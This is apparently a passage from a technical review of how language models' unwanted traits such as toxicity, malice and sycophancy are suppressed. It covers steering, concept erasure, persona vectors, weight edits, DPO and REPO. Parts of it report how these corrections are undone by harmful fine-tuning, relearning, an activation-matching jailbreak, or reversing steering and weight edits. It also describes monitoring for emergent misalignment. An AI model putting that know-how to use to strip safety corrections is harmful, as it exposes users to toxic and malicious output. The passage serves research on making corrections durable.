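Later training can still undo a deep correction, just as later information can undo a lexicographic revision. Qi and colleagues' deepened model lost less of its safety in harmless fine-tuning than the original did. Harmful fine-tuning still made it unsafe, though often less so than the original. More alignment training may not prevent this either. Ji and colleagues found that the further they had aligned a model, the faster it returned to its pretrained behaviour when they trained it in the opposite direction.

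## How steering changes behaviour without retraining

Fine-tuning corrects a model by changing its weights, and further fine-tuning can reverse those changes. Steering instead alters the model's activations while it runs, leaving the weights as they are. To steer the rude model, its developer would look for a direction in the activations associated with insulting people, then shift the activations in the opposite direction on every token the model processes.

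### Finding a direction and using it

The developer needs two sets of texts that differ in the trait, such as insulting replies and friendly ones. Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, set out the usual method. They run the model on every text, record the activations at a chosen layer, and average them over the tokens of each reply and then over each set. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

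s = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Dividing s by its length gives a direction, v, of length 1.

Suppose the layer had only two units, with average activations of (5, 4) for insulting replies and (2, 0) for friendly ones. Then s is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). The dot product h · v measures how far a list of activations, h, extends along v. It is 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2 for the average insulting reply and 1.2 for the average friendly one.

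The developer can then add a multiple of the direction or project it out:

- Adding: h′ = h + αv. A positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative α weakens it.
- Projecting out: h′ = h − (h · v)v. This removes whatever part of h lies along v.

| Operation | Average insulting reply | Average friendly reply | Gap along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 4) | (2, 0) | 5 |
| Subtract 2v | (3.8, 2.4) | (0.8, −1.6) | 5 |
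| Subtract 5v | (2, 0) | (−1, −4) | 5 |
| Project out v | (1.28, −0.96) | (1.28, −0.96) | 0 |

Subtraction reweights the trait without erasing it, because it shifts the activations for every reply by the same amount. A probe can still separate the insulting replies from the friendly ones as well as before, and adding the same multiple back restores the original activations exactly. For example, subtracting a toxicity direction in this way makes GPT-2 less toxic. The third row shows how strong steering can go wrong. Subtracting 5v moves the average insulting reply to where the average friendly one was, but it moves the average friendly reply to (−1, −4), which may not correspond to any ordinary text.

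Projection gives both averages the same activations, which erases the information about how far the old activations extended along v. Nobody could recover it from the new activations alone. But projection doesn't erase the trait from the model itself, because the weights that produced the old activations are unchanged.

### What linear erasure guarantees

*LEACE* (2023), named after its method of least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear classifier can detect a concept from a set of activations if and only if the average activations are the same whether or not the concept is present. A linear classifier scores a text by a weighted sum of its activations, so two groups of texts with the same average activations also get the same average score. The classifier then can't do better than giving every text the same answer.

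Many edits would make the averages match, and LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula reduces to

x′ = x − δ × (g · (x − μ)) / (g · δ), with g = Σ⁻¹δ

Here μ is the overall average, δ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary and how they vary together. If the example has as many insulting replies as friendly ones, LEACE moves both averages to the midpoint, (3.5, 2). *MidSteer* (2026) proves that plain projection is the special case in which the activations average zero and vary equally in every direction.

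The guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 for every friendly reply, while for insulting replies it is −1 half the time and 1 the other half. Both averages are 0, but squaring the activation separates the two sets perfectly. Even for linear classifiers, the guarantee concerns only convex losses, the kind normally used to train them, so a cutoff at 0.5 would still pick out half of the insulting replies. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about tests that rank texts by their scores.

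Neural networks can use information that linear erasure leaves behind. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a vision model to tell land birds from water birds, then applied LEACE at its ninth layer to remove information about the background. A newly fitted linear probe at that layer scored 0.59 on the background (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), while a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again. The average activations for land and water backgrounds matched after the erasure, but the activations still varied in different directions for each, and the next layers turned that difference into one that linear probes could detect.

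Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, say that earlier nonlinear methods erase more in practice but lack formal guarantees and often discard useful information. Their own method has a guarantee that holds if the erased concept is statistically independent of what remains and the original can be rebuilt perfectly from the two. Whether erasure appears to succeed also depends on the classifier used to test it. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) ran ten nonlinear classifiers against each method and concluded that earlier classifiers had mostly failed to detect the erased concept because they were hard to train, even though the information was still there.

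### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues automated the search for directions that correspond to character traits, which they called persona vectors. A language model turns a plain-language description of a trait into pairs of opposing instructions, and the model under study answers the same questions under each. For malice, *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists instructions such as "Prioritize cruelty in your answers", paired with a request for kindness. Another language model discards answers that don't follow their instruction. The persona vector is the difference between the studied model's average activations for the two remaining sets of answers.

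Persona vectors fit the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues cite related evidence that some internal features are active when people in the training text are sarcastic or sycophantic, and that the assistant shows the same trait when researchers inject the matching feature.

Directions like these can show when fine-tuning changes a model's character. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) extracted seven directions, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, from each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. As they fine-tuned the models, they measured how far the average activations on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each direction. They used four training datasets to learn how this drift related to misaligned answers, then tested the relationship on three others. The resulting monitor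 missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions of the models and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones.

The full set of seven measurements distinguished two versions of Llama that had drifted about equally far along the main axis of change, although one gave misaligned answers 4% of the time and the other 29%. A single number would have done worse, because harmless fine-tuning also moves the activations. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that this kind of monitor detects the drift at about the same time as the misalignment becomes measurable in the model's replies, so the monitor's main advantage may be lower cost. The same paper reports a finding by Galichin and colleagues that fine-tuning changes how strongly a model uses its existing features and doesn't create new ones, which would make fine-tuning a form of reweighting inside the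 model too.

Steering with persona vectors changes behaviour, but how much depends on the model. Perin and colleagues instructed two models to be malicious, make things up or be sycophantic, and had a language model score the replies from 0 to 100 for the trait. Subtracting the malice vector lowered the malice score from 95 to 59 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 70 to 13 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Sycophancy scores fell from 92 to 54 for Llama and from 65 to 11 for Qwen. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about one point at most. The researchers used a steering strength chosen to amplify traits and reversed its sign, so a strength chosen for suppression might work better.

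Steering does more harm when the unwanted trait overlaps with something useful. In *Follow-Up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) taught Qwen 2.5 7B 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Its accuracy on them rose from about 6% to 93%, but it also made up more answers to other questions. When they subtracted enough of the hallucination vector to bring made-up answers back down to their earlier level, accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%, and the model's MMLU score fell as well. Stating a new fact and inventing one both require the model to say something unfamiliar, so it is not surprising that suppressing invention also made the model worse at stating the new facts.

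### Steering during training

Chen and Arditi got a much better result by steering in the opposite direction during fine-tuning. They added the hallucination vector while the model learned the facts, then removed it. At the strength that brought hallucination back to its original level, the model had still learned 79% of the new facts, and its MMLU score was unaffected.

Adding a malice vector v to a model's activations during training can keep the model from becoming more malicious, because training changes the weights only as far as this lowers the loss. Suppose the loss on the training examples is lowest when activations extend 5 units along the malice direction, but the model's extend only 1. Ordinary training would change the weights to supply the other 4 units. If the developer supplies them by adding 4v, changing the weights in that way would do little to lower the loss. When the developer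 stops adding the vector, the model's activations return to about 1. Inoculation prompting does something similar with an instruction instead of a vector.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested this by fine-tuning Qwen 2.5 7B on subtly bad answers in four subjects, with and without adding a malice vector. They measured how often it gave misaligned answers to general questions and to questions on the subject it had studied:

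| Subject | General questions, ordinary training | General questions, with vector | Same subject, ordinary training | Same subject, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 52% | 51% |
| Law | 25.3% | 1.0% | 23% | 4% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 0.2% | 52% | 30% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 17% | 6% |

The vector prevented about 97% of the general misalignment on average, but except with code, it also stopped the model learning much of what was in the training examples. Some of that learning was unwanted, such as how to give bad legal advice, but the vector could also block a skill the developer wanted. When Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a smaller model school maths, its accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without the vector. With a weak malice vector it stayed at 66%, and with a strong one it fell to 38%. In reinforcement learning a model learns from its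 own answers, so a vector that makes those answers worse probably leaves it with little to learn from. Mixing 5% of carefully chosen harmless examples into the training data prevented almost as much general misalignment as the vector and let the model learn normally.

Projection during training is more drastic. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that projecting a small group of persona directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while projecting out random directions changed nothing. Removing the persona directions also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. Applying the same projection to the weight updates instead of the activations had no effect.

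Fel and colleagues tried to make a model rely less on a concept without losing the ability to represent it. Preference training makes the language model OLMo 3 more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objects, although less than 1% of the training examples look sycophantic, so filtering the data hardly helps. They added a penalty to the training loss for each pair of replies, equal to the square of

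(change in the model's preference per unit along v) × (h · v)

where v is the sycophancy direction. The penalty is zero if the preference doesn't depend on v, even when the activations extend far along it. The trained model was about as sycophantic as before preference training and kept nearly all of the gains in ability. A new linear probe could still detect sycophancy perfectly, so this was reweighting by design.

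Training against a direction can also move the concept to a different direction. When Fel and colleagues penalised one fixed direction in their bird classifier, the model began encoding the background along another, so they had to recalculate the direction every 100 steps.

### Arithmetic on weights

Steering during use has to be repeated for every token. A developer can make a similar change permanent by adding and subtracting weights. If θ₀ stands for a model's weights and θ₁ for its weights after fine-tuning on a trait, the task vector is τ = θ₁ − θ₀, and the developer sets

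new weights = θ₀ + ατ

With α at 1, this gives the fine-tuned model. Values between 0 and 1 give a weaker trait, and negative values should suppress it.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, made such vectors for five traits that psychologists use to describe personality. Varying α moved Llama 3.1 8B's agreeableness score from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale, and for each trait the correlation between α and the score was above 0.9. When they adjusted all five traits at once, the average correlation fell to between 0.58 and 0.65, depending on how they combined the vectors. Describing the desired personality in a prompt gave a higher correlation, 0.83.

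Perin and colleagues edit the weights without fine-tuning. They use a layer's steering vector v to change its weight matrix W to W + αvaᵀ, where a is a vector calculated from W and the layer's typical input. For an input x, this adds α(a · x)v to the output, so the size of the push along v depends on the input, whereas ordinary steering always adds the same amount. The table compares this edit with steering and with two methods that require fine-tuning. One subtracts a task vector, and the other, contrastive weight steering, uses the difference between a model trained towards the trait and one trained away from it. The scores are again for models instructed to show the trait, and lower scores mean stronger suppression.

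| Model and trait | No correction | Steering | Edit without fine-tuning | Task vector | Contrastive weight steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, malice | 95 | 59 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Llama, hallucination | 98 | 79 | 2 | 26 | 3 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92 | 54 | 15 | 32 | 25 |
| Qwen, malice | 70 | 13 | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 80 | 39 | 0 | 34 | 0 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 65 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 6 |

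In most cases, weight edits suppressed the traits much more than steering did, but they sometimes severely damaged the model. After contrastive weight steering against hallucination, Llama's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 77% to 0.3%. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) warns more generally that subtracting too much of a task vector harms abilities beyond the target.

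The large effects in the table also come from an artificial test in which the prompt tells the model to show the trait. In separate tests of whether Llama agrees with a user's opinions, the edit without fine-tuning lowered sycophancy from 95% to 92% on questions about language research, from 91% to 88% on philosophy and from 83% to 75% on politics. A developer whose model insults people without being told to should expect changes closer to these smaller ones.

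Editing a model's weights does not ensure that a disposition is gone either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes three such edits made after harmful fine-tuning, none of which removed the disposition. In one case, about 97% of the activation pattern that carried it re-formed in the subspace the edit had cleared.

### Traits that share directions

All of these methods assume that a trait has its own direction. The evidence for this is mixed. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a vector made from examples of sycophancy with vectors for general roles, such as a sceptic, a judge and a devil's advocate. The role vectors were almost at right angles to the sycophancy vector, yet on average they had 68% of its effect on one model and 98% on another. So steering in quite different directions can make a model less sycophantic,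 and projecting out one of them may leave the others.

Some of the reduction in sycophancy did not depend on the vector's direction. On the second model, Qwen 3 32B, random vectors of the same size also reduced sycophancy on average. Stronger steering made the model incoherent. With a pacifist vector at two and a half times the strength used for the sceptic vector, it repeated "the truth that is the truth" over and over.

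Subtracting a bad trait may also fail to produce its opposite. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) fine-tuned a small model separately on each of 24 traits and compared how the activations moved. About half of each movement was along an axis common to all the traits. With that axis removed, traits that are opposites in behaviour, such as caring about people and acquiring resources, pointed in opposite directions no more than random pairs did. Subtracting rudeness, for example, may therefore make an assistant bland or evasive rather than courteous.

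When two directions overlap, steering along one affects the other. If v and another direction u have a dot product of 0.3, subtracting 5v also moves the activations by −1.5 along u. Li and colleagues note that some overlap is inevitable when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. With N features in M dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M))

This is 0.43 for 12 features in 4 dimensions, but in a layer with 4,096 dimensions it never exceeds about 0.016, however many features there are. Crowding alone therefore doesn't force large side effects on any one trait in a large model. It seems more likely that traits overlap because they are related. In Perin and colleagues' experiments, an edit against hallucination also reduced Llama's malice from 95 to 26.

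Tests of general knowledge can miss such effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added persona vectors during fine-tuning and checked whether the models still refused harmful requests. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points. But when one model was trained on data that teaches hallucination, adding the hallucination vector reduced its compliance with a standard set of harmful requests from 72% to 4%, while its hallucination score stayed above 77%. The vector changed refusals far more than the trait it was meant to control. This side effect was welcome, and much of it may have come from preventing damage that the training data would otherwise have done. With the sycophancy vector, Llama's compliance rose from 8% to 12% on the same requests and fell slightly on a second set. The largest model's compliance on that second set rose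 from 42% to 59%.

These figures come from single runs. Chen and Arditi may also have suppressed hallucination more successfully than Tang and colleagues because they steered every layer rather than just one. Goyal and Daumé say in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that researchers have seldom tested whether steering leaves related behaviours unchanged. For the rude model, those behaviours would include criticising frankly and quoting an insult when a user asks what somebody said.

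### Who controls the switch

Steering takes little compute and is easy to adjust. Kaczér and colleagues needed less than an hour on one graphics processor to compute a persona vector. The model keeps its knowledge of insults throughout, so a company could subtract the rudeness vector in customer service, subtract a smaller multiple for a comedy writer, and turn steering off for a teacher who wants realistic examples of bullying.

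The same flexibility makes steering useless against anyone who runs the weights on their own computer. They can leave out the subtraction, without needing a jailbreak or even fine-tuning on a few rude conversations. An edit to the weights can't be left out this way, but if the original model is also public, anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other to find the edit and then reverse it. Steering during training is harder to undo, since the developer has already removed the vector by the time the model is released. But it can only keep a model from picking up a trait during that training, so it wouldn't remove the insults the rude model had learned long before.

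## Toxic language corrected in both ways

Researchers have tried to make models less toxic by steering them, training them on preferences and erasing toxicity from their activations. Several of these attempts used the same model and prompts, so toxic language allows the most direct comparison of reweighting and erasing on a single disposition. "Toxic" covers slurs, obscenity and sexual abuse as well as the insults of the rude model.

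### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee and colleagues fitted the toxicity probe to GPT-2 medium and used it to look for the weights that produce toxic text. The probe's coefficients define a direction in the activations, so they searched for weights that push the activations in that direction.

GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, each with a block of 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has two lists of weights, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. If x is the list of activations that reaches the block, the block adds this to it:

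Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

The function σ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative ones into numbers close to zero. The key vector therefore determines when a neuron switches on, and the value vector determines what it adds. The model also has a list of numbers, e, for each word. If we ignore later layers, a neuron multiplies the word's probability by exp(mᵢ × (e · vᵢ)) before the model rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. If mᵢ is 4 and e · vᵢ is 0.5, the word becomes about seven times as likely relative to a word the neuron doesn't affect.

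The researchers picked out the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction and listed the words that some of them promote. One promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Another promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward", and others promote swear words or sexual terms.

The researchers then tested steering by subtracting a toxic direction from GPT-2's last-layer activations while it continued 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text. Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, estimated how likely people were to find each continuation toxic.

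For comparison, they trained the model with DPO, which makes preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones. They built 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's most likely one. To produce the rejected one, they used the probe to push GPT-2 towards toxic text as it wrote. Training needed only about 6,000 of the pairs.

| Correction to GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
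|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtract one toxic value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtract the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |
| DPO, then reversed | 0.458 | 23.3 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The researchers chose a steering strength that gave about the same perplexity as DPO. At that strength, subtracting a single direction reduced toxicity 85% as much as DPO did.

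### An offset that avoids the toxic neurons

DPO hardly changed the weights. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was above 0.99 between every set of weights and its original version, including the toxic key and value vectors. But the toxic neurons switched on less because the activations reaching them had all moved by a similar amount in a similar direction, a shift Lee and colleagues call an offset.

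The offset came from many tiny changes in earlier layers, where most value vectors had moved in the direction opposite to the offset. This works because σ gives an idle neuron a slightly negative activation, and most neurons are idle on any given text. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its value vector moves by −d, the neuron's output moves by +0.1d. Thousands of idle neurons can together shift the activations while each weight barely changes. Lee and colleagues suspect that DPO spreads the change across so many weights because it penalises departures from the original model.

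If the toxic vectors were intact but seldom triggered, making them easier to trigger should bring the toxicity back. The researchers made a few of the toxic neurons more sensitive, and the toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level. This is stronger evidence than a relearning test because the model received no training and saw no new toxic text, so the ability to write it must still have been in the weights.

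### Why toxic neurons explain only part of the correction

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, found this account incomplete. They applied DPO to four models. To measure how much of its effect came from the toxic neurons, they ran each original model with chosen neurons fixed at their average activations after DPO. Fixing the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 16% in Mistral 7B, and only about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

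The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by how far its value vector extends along the toxic direction. There are four ways to lower it, shown here with invented numbers:

| Value vector | Activation before | Activation after | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (0.3) | 2 | 1.8 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
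| Toxic (0.3) | −0.1 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.045 |
| Anti-toxic (−0.3) | 2 | 2.2 | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Anti-toxic (−0.3) | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.015 |

Lee and colleagues had examined only the kind of neuron in the top row. In GPT-2 medium, these made up 7% of the neurons whose contribution fell, while those in the bottom row made up 51%. DPO moved 52% to 58% of neurons, depending on the model, away from toxicity and the rest towards it, so the correction is the difference between two large, opposing effects.

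Fixing all four groups at their activations after DPO lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, or more:

| Model | No correction | 256 toxic neurons | All four groups | DPO | Editing without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.125 |

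The four groups consist, by definition, of neurons that moved away from toxicity, so some reduction in toxicity was to be expected. The method in the last column is a better test because it uses nothing from the DPO-trained models. The researchers changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each, in the direction given in the table of four cases. This matched or beat DPO on toxicity, but it lowered the score for how well Llama's continuations overlapped with the real Wikipedia text from 0.225 to 0.196, while DPO left it at 0.221.

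The analysis also treats toxicity as a single direction. Yang and colleagues tried using three directions for GPT-2 instead, roughly for curses, milder insults and sexual terms. About three-quarters of the value vectors were then toxic along one direction and anti-toxic along another, so the four groups no longer made sense.

In the new account, the correction happens in a different place, but DPO still reweights toxicity without erasing it. After DPO, the value vectors of all four models had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with their originals. Yang and colleagues infer that small disturbances almost anywhere in the network, not just in the toxic neurons, might bring the toxicity back.

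### How REPO tries to erase toxicity

*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO, which uses the dataset of 24,576 pairs differently from DPO. DPO changes how likely the two continuations are, while REPO trains the model to give the toxic continuation the same activations as the harmless one.

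The retain loss keeps the model's behaviour the same on harmless text. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the new model's, averaged over all tokens of the prompt and the harmless continuation.

The erasure loss comes from a discriminator, a small added network that takes as input the model's last-layer activations for one token at a time. It outputs q, the probability that the token came from a toxic continuation. Its loss is −log q for a token that did and −log(1 − q) for one that didn't. If the activations carry no information about which kind of continuation the token came from, the discriminator's best output is always 0.5, which gives a loss of about 0.69.

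The discriminator trains to lower its own loss, while the language model trains to minimise

α × retain loss − (1 − α) × discriminator loss

where α, between 0 and 1, balances the two aims. The minus sign means that the model gains when the discriminator does badly. Both networks can train in the same step thanks to gradient reversal. The discriminator's gradient shows how to change the activations so as to make toxic tokens easier to spot, and REPO flips its sign before passing it back to the language model, which then makes them harder to spot.

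This should affect what the model writes, because GPT-2 calculates next-token probabilities directly from its last-layer activations. If those activations were identical for the two continuations, a model halfway through an insult would continue as if it had been writing the polite version. REPO also trains on every token of the toxic text, whereas ordinary safety training mainly changes the first few words of a reply.

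When the researchers applied the discriminator to activations averaged over short stretches of text instead of to each token separately, the changes spread to neighbouring words and the results got worse. A purely linear discriminator left GPT-2 small's toxicity on the toxic half of the pairs at 0.136, compared with 0.102 for one with an extra layer.

### What REPO achieved

In the main comparison on GPT-2 small, REPO reduced toxicity on the toxic half of the pairs from about 0.28 to 0.0961. NPO, which treats toxic texts only as rejected examples, reduced it to 0.1392. DPO reduced it to 0.1506, and RMU, which scrambles the activations on unwanted text, reduced it to 0.1527.

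REPO did little measurable harm to other abilities. GPT-2 small's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 28.0 to 28.2, and Gemma 2B's score on the general knowledge test MMLU rose from 41.8% to 42.2%. On the toxic continuations, however, GPT-2 small's perplexity rose from 18 to 71, which means the model assigned such text a much lower probability. RMU raised it above 2,000, and the model trained with it often answered toxic prompts with gibberish, which can get the same low toxicity score as a successful correction.

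The researchers then tried to bring the toxicity back. In one relearning test, they fine-tuned the corrected models three times over on ten toxic examples. In another, they used harmless examples from the retain set, 1,000 of them according to the main text but 100 according to the appendix. They also tried an enhanced jailbreak, which searches for a prompt that makes the corrected model's activations resemble the original model's. The table gives toxicity on the 1,199 provocative prompts:

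| Model and method | After correction | After 10 toxic examples | After harmless examples | Under enhanced jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (originally 0.513), REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.207 | 0.208 |
| GPT-2 medium, DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.237 | 0.660 |
| GPT-2 medium, NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.245 | 0.347 |
| GPT-2 medium, RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.362 | 0.389 |
| Gemma 2B (originally 0.486), REPO | 0.215 | 0.257 | 0.216 | 0.217 |
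| Gemma 2B, DPO | 0.244 | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.269 |
| Gemma 2B, NPO | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.453 | 0.472 |
| Gemma 2B, RMU | 0.356 | 0.579 | 0.344 | 0.358 |

REPO did best in every column. After ten toxic examples, GPT-2 medium regained 29% of the toxicity that REPO had removed, compared with 46% for DPO and 52% for NPO. The methods differed most under the jailbreak, which made the DPO model more toxic than the original and had almost no effect on the REPO model.

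REPO's lead is smaller elsewhere. On the paired data, retraining on ten toxic examples raised GPT-2 medium's toxicity by 0.053 after REPO, 0.056 after DPO and 0.059 after NPO, so REPO ended lowest mainly because it had started lowest. Retraining on harmless examples barely affected any of the GPT-2 models, so that test is little help in comparing the methods. For Gemma with DPO, the reported scores after toxic and harmless retraining are identical on both sets of prompts, which may be a copying error.

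### Did REPO erase anything?

Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues present REPO as erasing the representations that produce toxic text, but their evidence fits a stronger form of reweighting about as well. In their appendix, they report that the key and value vectors of the 2,000 neurons most aligned with toxicity hardly changed under REPO, DPO or NPO, with cosine similarities close to 1. REPO changed these toxic vectors slightly more than DPO and NPO did, and it changed the neurons' activations much more. Lee and colleagues found that toxic vectors also remain but activate less after DPO, and they took this as evidence that DPO bypasses toxicity. Nobody seems to have tested whether their method of reversing DPO also works on a REPO model.

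The discriminator's failure wouldn't prove erasure either. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018) used gradient reversal to hide facts about writers, such as their demographic group, from a classifier. It reports that the classifier seemed to have failed completely during training, yet a new one still recovered a substantial amount of the hidden information. *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records* (2019) describes how to test for this by freezing the corrected network and continuing to train the classifier. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues don't report running this test, although they criticise earlier methods for leaving toxic directions that linear probes can still find.

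Even a successful test at the last layer would not show whether the model can recognise toxicity. A transformer such as GPT-2 uses the last layer's output for a token only to predict the next one. When the model processes later words, it uses what earlier layers computed about the insult. REPO changed those earlier layers much less, so the model might still recognise an insult without continuing it. This would be the ideal outcome for the rude model, but the paper doesn't test for it, and neither perplexity nor MMLU measures whether a model can explain why a remark is hurtful.

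*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) describes a simple test of this kind for a steering method. The researchers asked an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B about the history of swear words and why racial slurs are harmful. From reading the answers, they judged that the model knew as much with steering as without it, though steering had censored or garbled some of the toxic words in its answers. They argue that detoxification should work this way.

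A model can also become less toxic without losing the distinction between toxic and harmless text. *CausalDetox* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to separate the two more clearly in its activations, the opposite of REPO's aim, and then steered the toxic activations elsewhere. The evidence for the clearer separation is a two-dimensional plot of one small part of the network, so it shows only that the approach is possible.

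Another explanation for REPO's durability is that it changed the model more. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was twice DPO's on GPT-2 small and five times DPO's on the other two models. REPO also moved the weights substantially further from their original values, and Siddiqui and colleagues had found that image classifiers resisted relearning better when unlearning moved the weights further. Separating the effect of erasure from that of a bigger change would require training a DPO model until it was as toxic as the REPO model, or until its weights had moved as far, and then attacking both. The comparison also lacks a model that never saw toxic text, so it doesn't show how much of the relapse after ten examples was new learning.

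REPO therefore shows that training on activations can correct a model more deeply and durably than training on outputs with the same data, but it doesn't yet show that the correction lasts because the toxicity is gone.

### Tests on larger models

The REPO experiments used three small base models without chat training. Two other studies from 2026 used larger models, though neither tested REPO. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their objective for unlearning dangerous knowledge, modelled on RMU, lowered toxicity by only 2% to 3%. They lowered it by 6% to 24% by fitting a separate toxicity probe at each of nine layers and training the model to make its activations on toxic text perpendicular to every probe's direction.

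The correction had to cover several layers because the toxic direction changes as text passes through the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions for most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and correcting only one or two layers hardly helped. These results suggest that a method for removing facts may not work on a disposition. But the study includes no relearning test, so it is unclear whether the new method erases toxicity or only suppresses it.

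In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tried to remove several kinds of knowledge and two dispositions, abusiveness (using examples about cruelty to animals) and sycophancy, from models with 8 to 16 billion parameters. Like minor component unlearning, their method avoids changes along the dominant directions, because retraining easily reverses such changes. On Llama 3.1 8B, older methods such as NPO matched it on abusiveness at first, but fine-tuning on similar examples fully reversed their effects.

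RepSelect's effects lasted better, though far less well for abusiveness than for knowledge. After retraining, the average probability that Llama gave each token of an abusive answer was 0.178, up from 0.128 just after unlearning. For answers about hazardous biology, it was 0.033, up from 0.017. Sondej and colleagues report a lasting reduction in abusiveness of 13% per token and point out that this compounds. Since 0.87⁵⁰ is about 0.001, a particular 50-token answer becomes about a thousand times less likely. But an abusive answer can be written in many ways, so the model won't necessarily be abusive a thousand times less often.

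They also found that a disposition has to be active before training can remove it properly. Before unlearning, they briefly trained the model to show the unwanted behaviour, and they discarded that training afterwards. Skipping this step made no difference for hazardous knowledge, which the model displays anyway, but it reduced the benefit by 14% to 66% for the two dispositions and for facts about real people.

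### What a toxicity score can support

The studies of GPT-2 medium all used the same 1,199 prompts, but their scores for the uncorrected model differ. Lee and colleagues got 0.453 and Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues got 0.513, both with Perspective. Yang and colleagues got 0.545 with another classifier. The two Perspective scores differ by 0.060, more than three times the difference between REPO and DPO on that model before any attack (0.206 and 0.224).

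Differences in how the researchers generated the text may explain part of this. Jigsaw also retrained Perspective without numbering the versions. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored old text with a newer version and found that the ranking of models on a public benchmark changed. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that rescoring the collection from which the 1,199 prompts come moved about 10,000 prompts from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 the other way. Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons between papers, if the researchers scored everything at about the same time.

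Perspective also scores text without its context. Hartmann and colleagues list typical errors, such as mistaking replies that oppose hate speech for hate speech and missing hostility that depends on background knowledge. A corrected model could therefore score well by dropping swear words while still belittling people politely, or score badly for quoting an insult to explain it. REPO changes activations almost entirely on the toxic words themselves, so it may have removed toxic vocabulary more than a tendency to hurt people.

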